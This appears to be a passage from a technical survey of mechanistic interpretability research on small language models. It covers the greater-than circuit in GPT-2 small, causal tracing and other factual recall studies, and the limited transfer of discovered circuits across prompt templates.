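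Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by excluding all years that are single tokens. They also dropped the highest and lowest remaining start year in each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer that GPT-2 would naturally write as two tokens. For example, no year after 1799 begins with 17, and the only year before 1701 that begins with 17 is 1700, which is a single token. This leaves start years ending in 02 to 98.

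Altogether, Hanna and colleagues fixed the following:

- There is one template, with a noun from the list of 120.
- The century digits run from 11 to 17, and the last two digits of the start year run from 02 to 98.
- The event has to end in the century in which it began, because the prompt already contains the century of the end year.
- Every two-digit year above the start year counts as right, and every other two-digit year counts as wrong.
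- The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with 01 as the last two digits of the start year, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17".

The greater-than paper is inconsistent about its range of years. Seven centuries with 97 start years each make 679, but the paper also describes drawing from 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. Both ranges leave out the 1900s.

Hanna and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 small needs to be given the century. They removed the final "17" from the prompt and looked at the model's 100 most probable next tokens, which held 95% of the probability. About 94% of that 95% went to valid continuations, either a century at least as late or a complete later year. So the model can probably do the task without being given the century, although the circuit doesn't cover that version.

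### Measuring an answer with many right versions

A prompt that starts in 1732 has 67 right answers, from 33 to 99, so a logit difference between two tokens won't do. Hanna and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of all the years after the start year and subtracted the probabilities of the rest:

probability difference = sum of P(year) for years above YY − sum of P(year) for years up to YY

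Suppose the model gives 85% to years above 32, 5% to years up to 32 and 10% to other words. The probability difference is then 80 percentage points. Unlike a logit difference, it doesn't split into a sum of contributions from heads and MLPs, so Hanna and colleagues had to rely on patching to measure each component's effect.

A model that always answered "99" would score perfectly on this measure without comparing anything. They therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it.

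Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most probable next token was a valid year every time. Its probabilities for valid years dropped off 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because wars and dynasties in its training text tend to last about that long.

### Heads that carry the year, and MLPs that compare it

Hanna and colleagues also searched backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had, but included MLPs from the start. They replaced the input to one component at a time with its input from the 01 prompt and measured the change in the probability difference. If a component normally raises the probability of years after 32, the 01 input makes it raise the probability of years after 01 instead, and the model makes more errors.

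The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. An MLP works at one position, and the start year "32" is several words before the end of the prompt, so some heads must move it to the end. Patching the inputs of the MLPs revealed seven such heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also appear in the IOI circuit as induction heads.

At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the start year. Hanna and colleagues compared the heads' outputs with the direction for each token in the vocabulary. For a start year of 32, the heads raised the token "32" most. That answer is wrong, so the greater-than comparison must happen later in the model.

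The greater-than comparison is directly visible in the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10, which raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through other MLPs lowered it by 39%. MLP 10 acts mostly directly, and the same two patches lowered performance by 56% and 16%.

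No single neuron in MLP 10 makes the comparison. Each neuron raises or lowers a fixed pattern of years, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker. The right pattern depends on the start year, so several neurons have to combine to produce it. Together, the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons roughly computed greater-than, and adding more made the result sharper.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later found some of the same components using transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network that imitates an MLP but has only a few units active at a time, which makes each unit easier to interpret. On greater-than prompts, the most variable units in the transcoder for MLP 10 received their input through head 9.1 from earlier units that respond to two-digit numbers.

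Hanna and colleagues were less successful in explaining how the MLPs identify which years are later. In the vectors that reach the MLPs, the start years lie in order along a curve, but this ordering may be a by-product rather than the basis for the comparison. Removing the dimensions that show it changed performance little. A stronger method, which erased all the information about the year that a linear readout could recover from the heads' outputs, lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

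### How well the greater-than circuit works

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the normal prompt only through the circuit's connections and the 01 prompt through everything else. The circuit's probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. They report this as 89.5% of the original, although dividing the rounded scores gives about 89.0%. The circuit's cutoff sharpness was 8%, slightly higher than the full model's.

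They then reversed the test, giving the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the normal one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so GPT-2 small put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. The components outside the circuit can't do the task without it. Adding the earlier parts that prepare the start year, mainly MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer, gave a fuller circuit that scored 71.5% on the original test, almost the same as the smaller circuit.

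These figures aren't comparable with the 87% for IOI, because a circuit's measured faithfulness depends partly on which components the researchers leave intact. Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact, while Hanna and colleagues corrupted most of them. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reran the greater-than circuit both ways. The probability difference was 0.727 with most MLPs ablated, as in the original study, and 0.768 with all of them intact.

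### Other prompts that use the circuit, rightly and wrongly

Hanna and colleagues also tried prompts outside their template. They kept the two-digit answer and mostly checked whether path patching found the same components. The table gives their results, where 17YY stands for a year such as 1732.

| Prompt | Right answer | GPT-2 small's answer | Share of performance the original circuit recovers |
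|---|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later | Later | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $17YY to $17" | Higher | Higher | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Higher | Higher | 67.8% |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Earlier | Later | Over 90% |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Lower | Higher | Over 90% |
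| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Higher | YY again | Uses other components |

For the list of rising numbers, the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding those brought the recovered share to 90.3%.

In the two prompts that call for a smaller number, the circuit's activity causes the error. Hanna and colleagues found that patching its components improved the model's answers, which confirms that the circuit was pushing the model towards later years when earlier ones were correct. But in "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have given a correct answer, the model instead used different heads and MLPs and repeated the number.

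GPT-2 small also used the circuit on sequences of random years, for which no continuation is wrong. It mostly continued short sequences with a higher number, but this tendency weakened as the sequences grew longer and had disappeared by 20 numbers.

Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLPs might just store which years come after which, with the heads looking up the relevant entry. The related prompts also make "greater-than" seem a generous name, because the circuit raises the probability of later numbers on all of them, whether or not the question calls for later numbers.

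### Tokenization as a filter

Tokenization filtered both datasets by how common their names or years are in text, but in opposite directions. The IOI prompts use only single-token names, which keeps common names and drops rare ones because the tokenizer gives common strings their own token. The greater-than prompts use only years that split into two tokens, which drops the years people write about most. A model's handling of a name or a year may well depend on how often it has seen it. The studies don't show whether the IOI circuit also copies a name that splits into three tokens, or whether GPT-2 small compares 1939 with 1945 the way it compares 1732 with 1763.

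The filter is still in use. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) wrote new IOI prompts for GPT-2 small and five retrained copies, using 12 templates filled with 149 names, 16 places and 16 objects, each a single token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose IOI partly because its single-token answer makes success easy to score.

Tokenization can determine which models a study includes. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test circuits for subtraction in several models, but ran the task only on Llama-3.1 8B. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into separate digits, so they need two predictions to produce a result such as 47. Zhang and colleagues also left out greater-than, because GPT-2 small's top answer is always right and there were no errors to study.

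Hanna and colleagues state these conditions in an appendix for researchers who want to find other circuits. They recommend tasks that the model can do, that have clearly defined right and wrong answers, and that need only one forward pass, which rules out generating longer text. The corrupted prompt should be the same length as the normal one and differ by only one or two tokens. They also warn that the choice of prompts in effect defines the phenomenon, so the prompts have to match what the researcher claims to explain. Their worked example is recalling facts, with "Paris is the capital of" as the normal prompt and "Rome is the capital of" as the corrupted one. They suggest choosing facts whose answers are ideally a single token.

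## Which facts do factual recall studies cover?

Factual recall prompts are nearly as uniform as prompts for choosing between two names or comparing two years, even though language models can recall facts about a very wide range of things. Researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, then turn it into a sentence that stops just before the object. For example, (Space Needle, city, Seattle) becomes "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and the model recalls the fact if it continues with "Seattle". Unlike in indirect object identification (IOI), the answer does not appear earlier in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from its weights.

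### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) looks up such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. For the corrupted run, they add noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, such as those of "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", which hides the subject from the model. They then repeat the noisy run but restore one vector from the clean run, at one position and one layer.

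The score is the probability of the right object, and the effect of a vector is the amount of probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(object) with one vector restored − P(object) in the corrupted run

Over 1,000 facts, the correct object's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, a loss of roughly 18.6 percentage points. Meng and colleagues expected the vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers to matter, because the model computes its prediction from them. They also found strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the vector there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss. At that position the model hasn't yet processed the words that specify which fact is needed.

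They then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring one layer's MLP output generally had a negligible effect. The result therefore points to a broad band of layers rather than a particular MLP.

To test the role of these MLPs further, Meng and colleagues restored a vector as before but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The MLPs between these layers evidently add something that the answer needs. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

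Using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues concluded in 2022 that middle-layer MLPs take in a subject and output remembered facts about it, which attention in higher layers copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP layer to insert a false fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. These edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, in line with the tracing results. The edits are weaker support than they seem, because Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that researchers can also change a fact by editing layers where tracing doesn't place it.

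The 1,000 facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built from ParaRel, a collection of facts and paraphrased prompts. CounterFact contains 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects, but only 749 different objects, an average of 60 per relation. Most questions therefore have a fairly short list of possible answers, such as cities, sports or companies.

To select facts that GPT-2 XL knew, they let the model continue each prompt, always taking its most probable next token. They kept a fact if the model named the right object before any other capitalised word. They then used all the text up to the object as the new prompt, so that the object comes next. If the model continued "The Space Needle is in" with "the city of Seattle", the words "the city of" became part of the prompt.

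The score covers "the correct object token", which the model predicts at the last position of the prompt. If an object has several tokens, a single prediction can cover only the first.

### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing identifies vectors with enough information to bring the answer back, but it doesn't show how the answer travels from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, investigated this with about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and arrived at three steps:

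1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many facts about the subject.
2. Attention moves information about the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right fact from the enriched subject.

To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues compared the vector at the last subject token with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the closest tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of each subject's 50 closest tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLPs play a larger role than causal tracing had suggested.

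"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" studies how information moves between positions by stopping the last position from attending to certain earlier words within a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%. Blocking the other words had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, so the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the facts about the subject do.

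The researchers tested the extraction step by checking whether the token that an attention layer favoured most at the last position was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. In these cases the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were selecting it and not just passing on the top candidate. In the other 31.8%, no attention layer favoured the answer most. The three steps describe the usual route for facts that the model gets right, but a sizeable minority don't fit the last step.

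Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia 2.8B reaches the right answer by adding up several incomplete contributions, which is one reason no single layer needs to rank that answer first. Subject heads attend to the subject and extract facts about it, even when they are irrelevant. One such head raises the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranks "Italy" above "Rome" and "Spain" because "Italy" gets support both as a fact about the Colosseum and as a country.

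### One relation and three sports

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a series of posts called Fact Finding. The team wanted to know how MLPs store facts in superposition, and chose a narrow task because it thought that understanding one instance deeply was more useful than covering everything at once. It made the following choices:

- The only relation is the sport that an athlete plays. This gives many examples of each answer, and the model usually has to combine a first name with a surname to identify the athlete.
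- The only sports are baseball, basketball and American football, and each is a single token.
- The model is Pythia 2.8B, the smallest that could do the task well for a large number of athletes.
- Every prompt begins with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about another athlete without the sport. The example improved the model's performance, and golf doesn't favour any of the three sports.
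- The 1,500 athletes are those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, out of several thousand from Wikidata.

The team acknowledged that this last filter probably introduced some bias. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 athletes and guessed one of the three sports at random for each, it would be right about 333 times, and a filter for correct answers would count those guesses as knowledge. The 50% threshold reduces the problem, since a model that is guessing will usually spread its probability over several sports.

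In the resulting circuit, attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the tokens of the athlete's name at its last token. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that represents the athlete's sport. Later heads, especially head 20 in layer 16, read the sport from that vector and raise that sport's logit.

The last part of the circuit was the easiest to simplify. When Google DeepMind replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear calculation taken from the weights of one attention head, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. The full model scored 100% because the athletes it got wrong had been filtered out. When the team also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and stopped after MLP 6, the simplified circuit got 85% of the athletes right, and it reached 94% with more MLP layers. Guessing among the three sports would give about 33%.

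The team couldn't explain the lookup in MLPs 2 to 6 or trace it to particular neurons, or even to a single layer. One hypothesis was that the first few MLPs give each full name a distinctive code and the later ones look up the sport for that code. If so, the sport should be unreadable until the coding is finished, but it became steadily easier to read from one layer to the next. After six to seven months of full-time work, the team more or less gave up. It suspected there might be little to find, because nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball and a network that memorises thousands of unrelated pairs has no rule to implement.

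The circuit therefore explains how the model assembles a name and how it reads out the sport, but not how it associates each name with a sport. Restricting the task to single-token answers and well-known athletes made those two steps tractable, but it did not make the association easier to understand. The Google DeepMind team conjectured that models use similar mechanisms for other kinds of fact, but it did not focus on this or claim to have explained recall in general.

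### What the filters leave out

The most obvious omission is facts that a model only partly knows. Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues, and Google DeepMind kept only facts that the model got right. Chughtai and colleagues accepted any fact whose answer had one of the ten highest logits, though the answer usually ranked first.

The editing experiments give some idea of how many facts this affects. Before making any edits, Meng and colleagues compared the probability of the true object with that of a false alternative. GPT-2 XL gave the false one a higher probability in 22.2% of 7,500 CounterFact records, and GPT-J did so in 16.3% of a smaller set. The models must get many more facts wrong when the true object has to outrank every other candidate. The studies don't show whether the lookup fails or whether the model finds the fact and then loses it before the output. The IOI circuit matched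 GPT-2 small's correct answers far better than its mistakes, so we shouldn't assume that models produce correct and incorrect answers in the same way.

Filtering for correct answers also doesn't guarantee that the model recalled anything. In one trace from Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL seems to guess that someone plays the piano mainly because the prompt contains the word "performing", and no MLPs at the subject's name have a decisive effect. An average over 1,000 facts may therefore mix recall with plausible guesses. The proportions probably differ between relations, since a musician's instrument is easier to guess than a person's place of birth.

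Objects that span several tokens cause a different problem. Geva and colleagues point out that what they call the attribute may be only the start of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Predicting that token is good progress, but it doesn't always settle the answer, since "United Kingdom" and "United States" begin with the same word. A study that stops after one token can't distinguish the two, or show whether the model retrieves a name as a whole or looks up the next piece after writing each one. Google DeepMind avoided this question by using three sports with single-token names. Its prompts include multi-token names only as subjects, and Chughtai and colleagues argue that reading a long name and producing one are different tasks for the model.

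A question such as which languages someone speaks may have several right answers, but causal tracing follows the probability of only one recorded object. The rule about capitalised words also removes a fact from the sample if, for example, the record gives "Italy" as a person's birthplace and the model first writes "Rome", even though the model may know both. The sports task avoids these problems because each athlete has one recorded sport and there are few alternatives, but it provides little evidence about how a model chooses among several correct answers.

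People rarely use a language model to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ask it to plan a trip or explain a news story, and it has to recall facts along the way. Some evidence suggests that the lookup also happens in such cases. Google DeepMind gave Pythia 2.8B only an athlete's name, without the question or the example about golf, and could still read the sport fairly accurately from the model's early layers. So the model looks up the sport when it processes the name, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The subject heads that raise "basketball" when the question is about a country are consistent with this.

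The editing experiments also tested longer text. Meng and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's weights so that it completed "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". The edited model then wrote longer passages in which Curie collaborated with a physician and invented a vaccine. This shows that changing an MLP layer at the point that causal tracing identified can affect free text, but not that the model normally relies on that layer when it writes about Curie. Chughtai and colleagues cite later work suggesting that such edits may just insert a "loud" fact that drowns out the original.

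Studies that use prompts with a single subject and relation don't cover questions that require the model to combine facts, such as naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands. The model would need to use the result of one lookup as the subject of another, and these prompts can't show how it does that.

### Other relations and other models

Even within CounterFact, some facts don't follow the average pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the decisive token is usually the last token of the subject, but Meng and colleagues show several exceptions. It is "Windows" for the developer of "Windows Media Player", "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", and, it seems, "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. These exceptions make sense, because "Windows" already identifies Microsoft and a French title suggests France. Where the model recalls a fact seems to depend on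 how much of the name is needed to identify the answer.

The components also vary with the relation. In Pythia 2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found one head that matters for both sports and countries, another that extracts a range of facts about countries, and a third that extracts "basketball" but no other sport. Google DeepMind found that the basketball head consistently matters for basketball players but only for some baseball players, while a different head consistently matters only for baseball players. A circuit for the relation "plays the sport of" is partly an average of circuits for particular sports.

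Hernandez and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 that a linear calculation can recover some facts from the model's vector for a subject. This retrieval is simple because one weight matrix can serve every subject in a relation. Google DeepMind's one-head readout for sports is an example, and the team took it directly from the model's weights without training anything. But the experiment tested only one relation with three possible answers, so it doesn't show whether retrieval is equally simple for relations with thousands of answers, such as a person's employer or spouse.

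Results also differ between models. Meng and colleagues found the same general pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but attention in the first layers played a larger role. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended causal tracing to 17 models, again using only facts that the models got right. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the outputs of early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect. Early attention layers had a larger effect in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from them, than in the other models. Choe and colleagues concluded that these Qwen and DeepSeek models store facts more in attention than in MLPs.

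However, one of Choe and colleagues' own tests suggested that MLPs mattered more than attention. They restored a vector but kept the most important layers of either attention or MLPs in their corrupted state. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the MLPs corrupted reduced the effect of restoring the vector by 83.55%, while keeping attention corrupted reduced it by only 8.25%. Choe and colleagues attribute this result to a limitation of the test, since information may bypass a blocked attention layer. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. By this measure, early attention was important in the Qwen models, though their appendix describes early attention and MLPs as both contributing.

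There is reasonable evidence that attention plays a larger role in Qwen, but only weak evidence that MLPs play a smaller one. In Pythia 2.8B, removing attention in layer 0 or 1 severely damaged recall of facts about athletes because those layers assemble the name, although the lookup happens in the MLPs. Early attention in Qwen might do the same job and store few facts itself. Choe and colleagues can't say what causes the difference between models, but one of the two explanations they explore is how the models split subjects into tokens. The number of layers is unlikely to explain it alone, because attention had no clear role in some models with few layers, such as GPT-2 small.

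### The three classic studies side by side

Of the three classic studies, only the one on indirect object identification (IOI) originally used a logit difference. Google DeepMind later used a logit difference for factual recall too, which was easy because every athlete's sport had an obvious wrong alternative.

For the IOI and greater-than tasks, researchers chose words and years that suited the tokenizer, and GPT-2 small did both tasks almost perfectly. Factual recall studies instead kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

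| | Indirect object identification (IOI) | Greater-than | Factual recall (causal tracing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
| Template | 15 templates, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | One template: "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX" | Templates for each relation, such as "[athlete] plays the sport of", plus any words the model adds before the object |
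| Answer | The name that appears only once | Any two-digit year above the start year | The one object recorded for the fact |
| Score | Logit of the right name minus logit of the repeated name | Summed probability of later years minus summed probability of the rest | Probability of the right object |
| Filter | Names, places and objects that are single tokens | Years that split into two tokens, with last digits from 02 to 98 | Facts for which the model names the right object before any other capitalised word |
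| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |

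## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts hold on others?

In indirect object identification (IOI), adding a distractor sentence that makes both names occur twice raised GPT-2 small's error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. The published rule, which is to discard repeated names, explains why these prompts are harder, but not how the model still prefers the right name on more than three quarters of them. A model that only followed this rule would have no names left and would have to guess.

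GPT-2 small also fails on some prompts that fit the templates exactly. Of the roughly nine million that ronakrm ran, it got about 125,000 (1.35%) wrong, and these failures cluster on particular names. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the logit difference averages 0.02, so on average the model barely favours the right name. When Lisa gives something to anyone else, it averages about 1.8, roughly half of what Wang and colleagues measured over all names. The model also does badly when Lisa gives something to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. The published description of the circuit does not distinguish Lisa from other names. GPT-2 medium got only 0.044% of the same sentences wrong and GPT-2 large 0.064%, and ronakrm found no obvious pattern in their errors, so the problem with Lisa may be specific to the smallest model.

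### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues tested only the model on their distractor prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit too. They wrote two variants of the IOI prompt and generated 200 prompts for each:

- **"Mary" twice:** after the opening clause about the store, the prompt adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink.
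- **"Mary" three times:** the prompt also adds "Mary sat on a bench".

On the longer variant, a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would wrongly produce "John". The table gives the average logit differences and the faithfulness, which is the circuit's share of the model's score. Nainani and colleagues built the extended circuit later.

| Prompts | GPT-2 small | Published circuit | Faithfulness | Extended circuit | Faithfulness |
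|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | – | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 | 77% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 | 79% |

The published circuit solves prompts on which it should fail, and it does much better on them than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. On the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the published circuit includes the connections that carry the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such connections for "Mary". The new prompts repeat "Mary" too, but the averages erase the evidence of that repetition. The circuit therefore detects only the repeated "John", suppresses that name and outputs "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label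 for the second mention of the subject.

The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still does fairly well.

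To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues restored the missing connections from the extra mentions of "Mary". This made the circuit's answers worse and therefore more like the model's. They also repeated the search with path patching and found no important heads beyond the original 26. GPT-2 small seems to use the same heads on all these prompts, with more information reaching them when more names repeat.

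The extended circuits reportedly share 92% and 85% of their connections with the published one. These figures are weaker evidence that the circuit carries over than they suggest, because the extended circuits consist of the published circuit's 110 connections plus 10 and 20 more, respectively. The extended circuits also miss more than a fifth of the model's score. The evidence that the heads carry over is better, because the search could have found new heads but found none.

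When both names repeat, the model's choice depends partly on their order. The logit difference averaged 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Nainani and colleagues found that the previous-token head 2.2 attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first, but they left the rest of the mechanism to future work.

A small experiment posted on a forum in August 2026 repeated the recipient's name inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Across 128 matched pairs of prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% when the park had a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated giver, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". So the model can detect that a name has occurred before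 without suppressing it much.

### Circuits that change with the template

The IOI variants suggest that one set of heads can cover several kinds of prompt, but work from 2026 on other tasks is less reassuring. That work uses automated tools that treat a model as a network of connections, or edges, such as the one from a head's output to a later MLP's input. The tools estimate how much each edge affects the answer and keep the most important ones. Researchers can then find a circuit for each version of a prompt and compare the circuits, usually with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or 0.33.

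*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement, among other tasks. A model should favour singular verbs after "The book on the table" and plural verbs after "The books on the table". The paper used 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version.

Testing whether a circuit holds on other prompts first requires dealing with noise, because the leading automated method can return different circuits for two batches of prompts from the same template. An alternative method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in 200 small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the score's sensitivity to that activation, then adds up the products across steps. The circuits it found were at least as stable from batch to batch as those of the leading method, and often more so.

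Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. They also found that circuits depended on the template on the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is less certain, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, did not reach the paper's faithfulness target.

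The agreement templates put the subject of the next verb in different places. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the subject is "senators", the first noun, and after "The teachers the parent", it is "parent", the second. Some difference between the circuits is therefore unsurprising, even though both templates test agreement.

To test whether the difference matters, Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits for these two prompts. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared only about 160. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. The prompt's own circuit favoured the right form by 7 points, but the circuit from the "senators" prompt favoured the wrong form by 22 points. On the "senators" prompt, the borrowed circuit worked fairly well, favouring the right form by 26 points, compared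 with 35 for the full model. This is one pair of prompts, picked to show that a borrowed circuit can favour the wrong form, so we can't tell from it how often that happens.

They also tested whether templates share a circuit in models that OpenAI had trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes circuits smaller. The circuits still differed between templates. On a task about closing a quotation in Python code, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in one sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. On a task about "else" and "elif", the overlap was 0.39 in both. The sparsest models had somewhat more overlap between templates, but also more between unrelated tasks, so the increase may not mean that the circuits for one task had merged.

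Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless. Their agreement result leaves room for more optimism, since GPT-2 small handled 30 versions of the task with only two groups of circuits, few enough for a researcher to describe.

### Borrowed circuits in three models

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, swapped circuits on a much larger scale, using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks were IOI, completing a repeated sequence, addition, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and should complete "Box D contains the" with "key".

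Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of tasks such as indirect object identification (IOI), changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the type of word. The IOI variants, for instance, included prompts with three people instead of two, prompts in the passive voice, and prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. Each circuit contained the 5% of edges with the highest scores. For each pair of comparable variants, they tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation would explain.

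| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The IOI results are the most relevant to the classic studies, and none of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. Sequence completion pairs always did, in all three models.

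A circuit found on one set of prompts can be much less faithful on another. In Qwen, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 93% on those prompts and 27% on prompts that ask about the eighth. The further apart two boxes were in the list, the less their circuits overlapped and the worse they transferred.

The accuracy figures also show that the original IOI templates make GPT-2 small look more accurate than it is on variants of the task. It got at least 98.8% of ordinary IOI prompts right in either name order, but only 68.4% when a filler sentence repeated the recipient's name and 60.8% with three people. Qwen and Llama got at least 98% on all of these. Nainani and colleagues say that GPT-2 small predicts the right name about 89% of the time when both names repeat. But 89% is the probability given by an average logit difference of 2.12 (odds of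 about 8 to 1), which needn't match the share of prompts that the model gets right.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

All of this fits the idea that a model has several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. It may also fit the idea that the model has more connections than it needs. A tool that keeps only some of them could then select different ones after a small change in the prompts, and so return different circuits for the same mechanism.

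Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this explanation by keeping the task and prompt structure fixed and changing only how common the words were. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whose training text is public, so anyone can count how often a word occurs in it. The model sees five random words, a sixth, ten others, and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that mixes the bands as ordinary text does. Three fresh datasets for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

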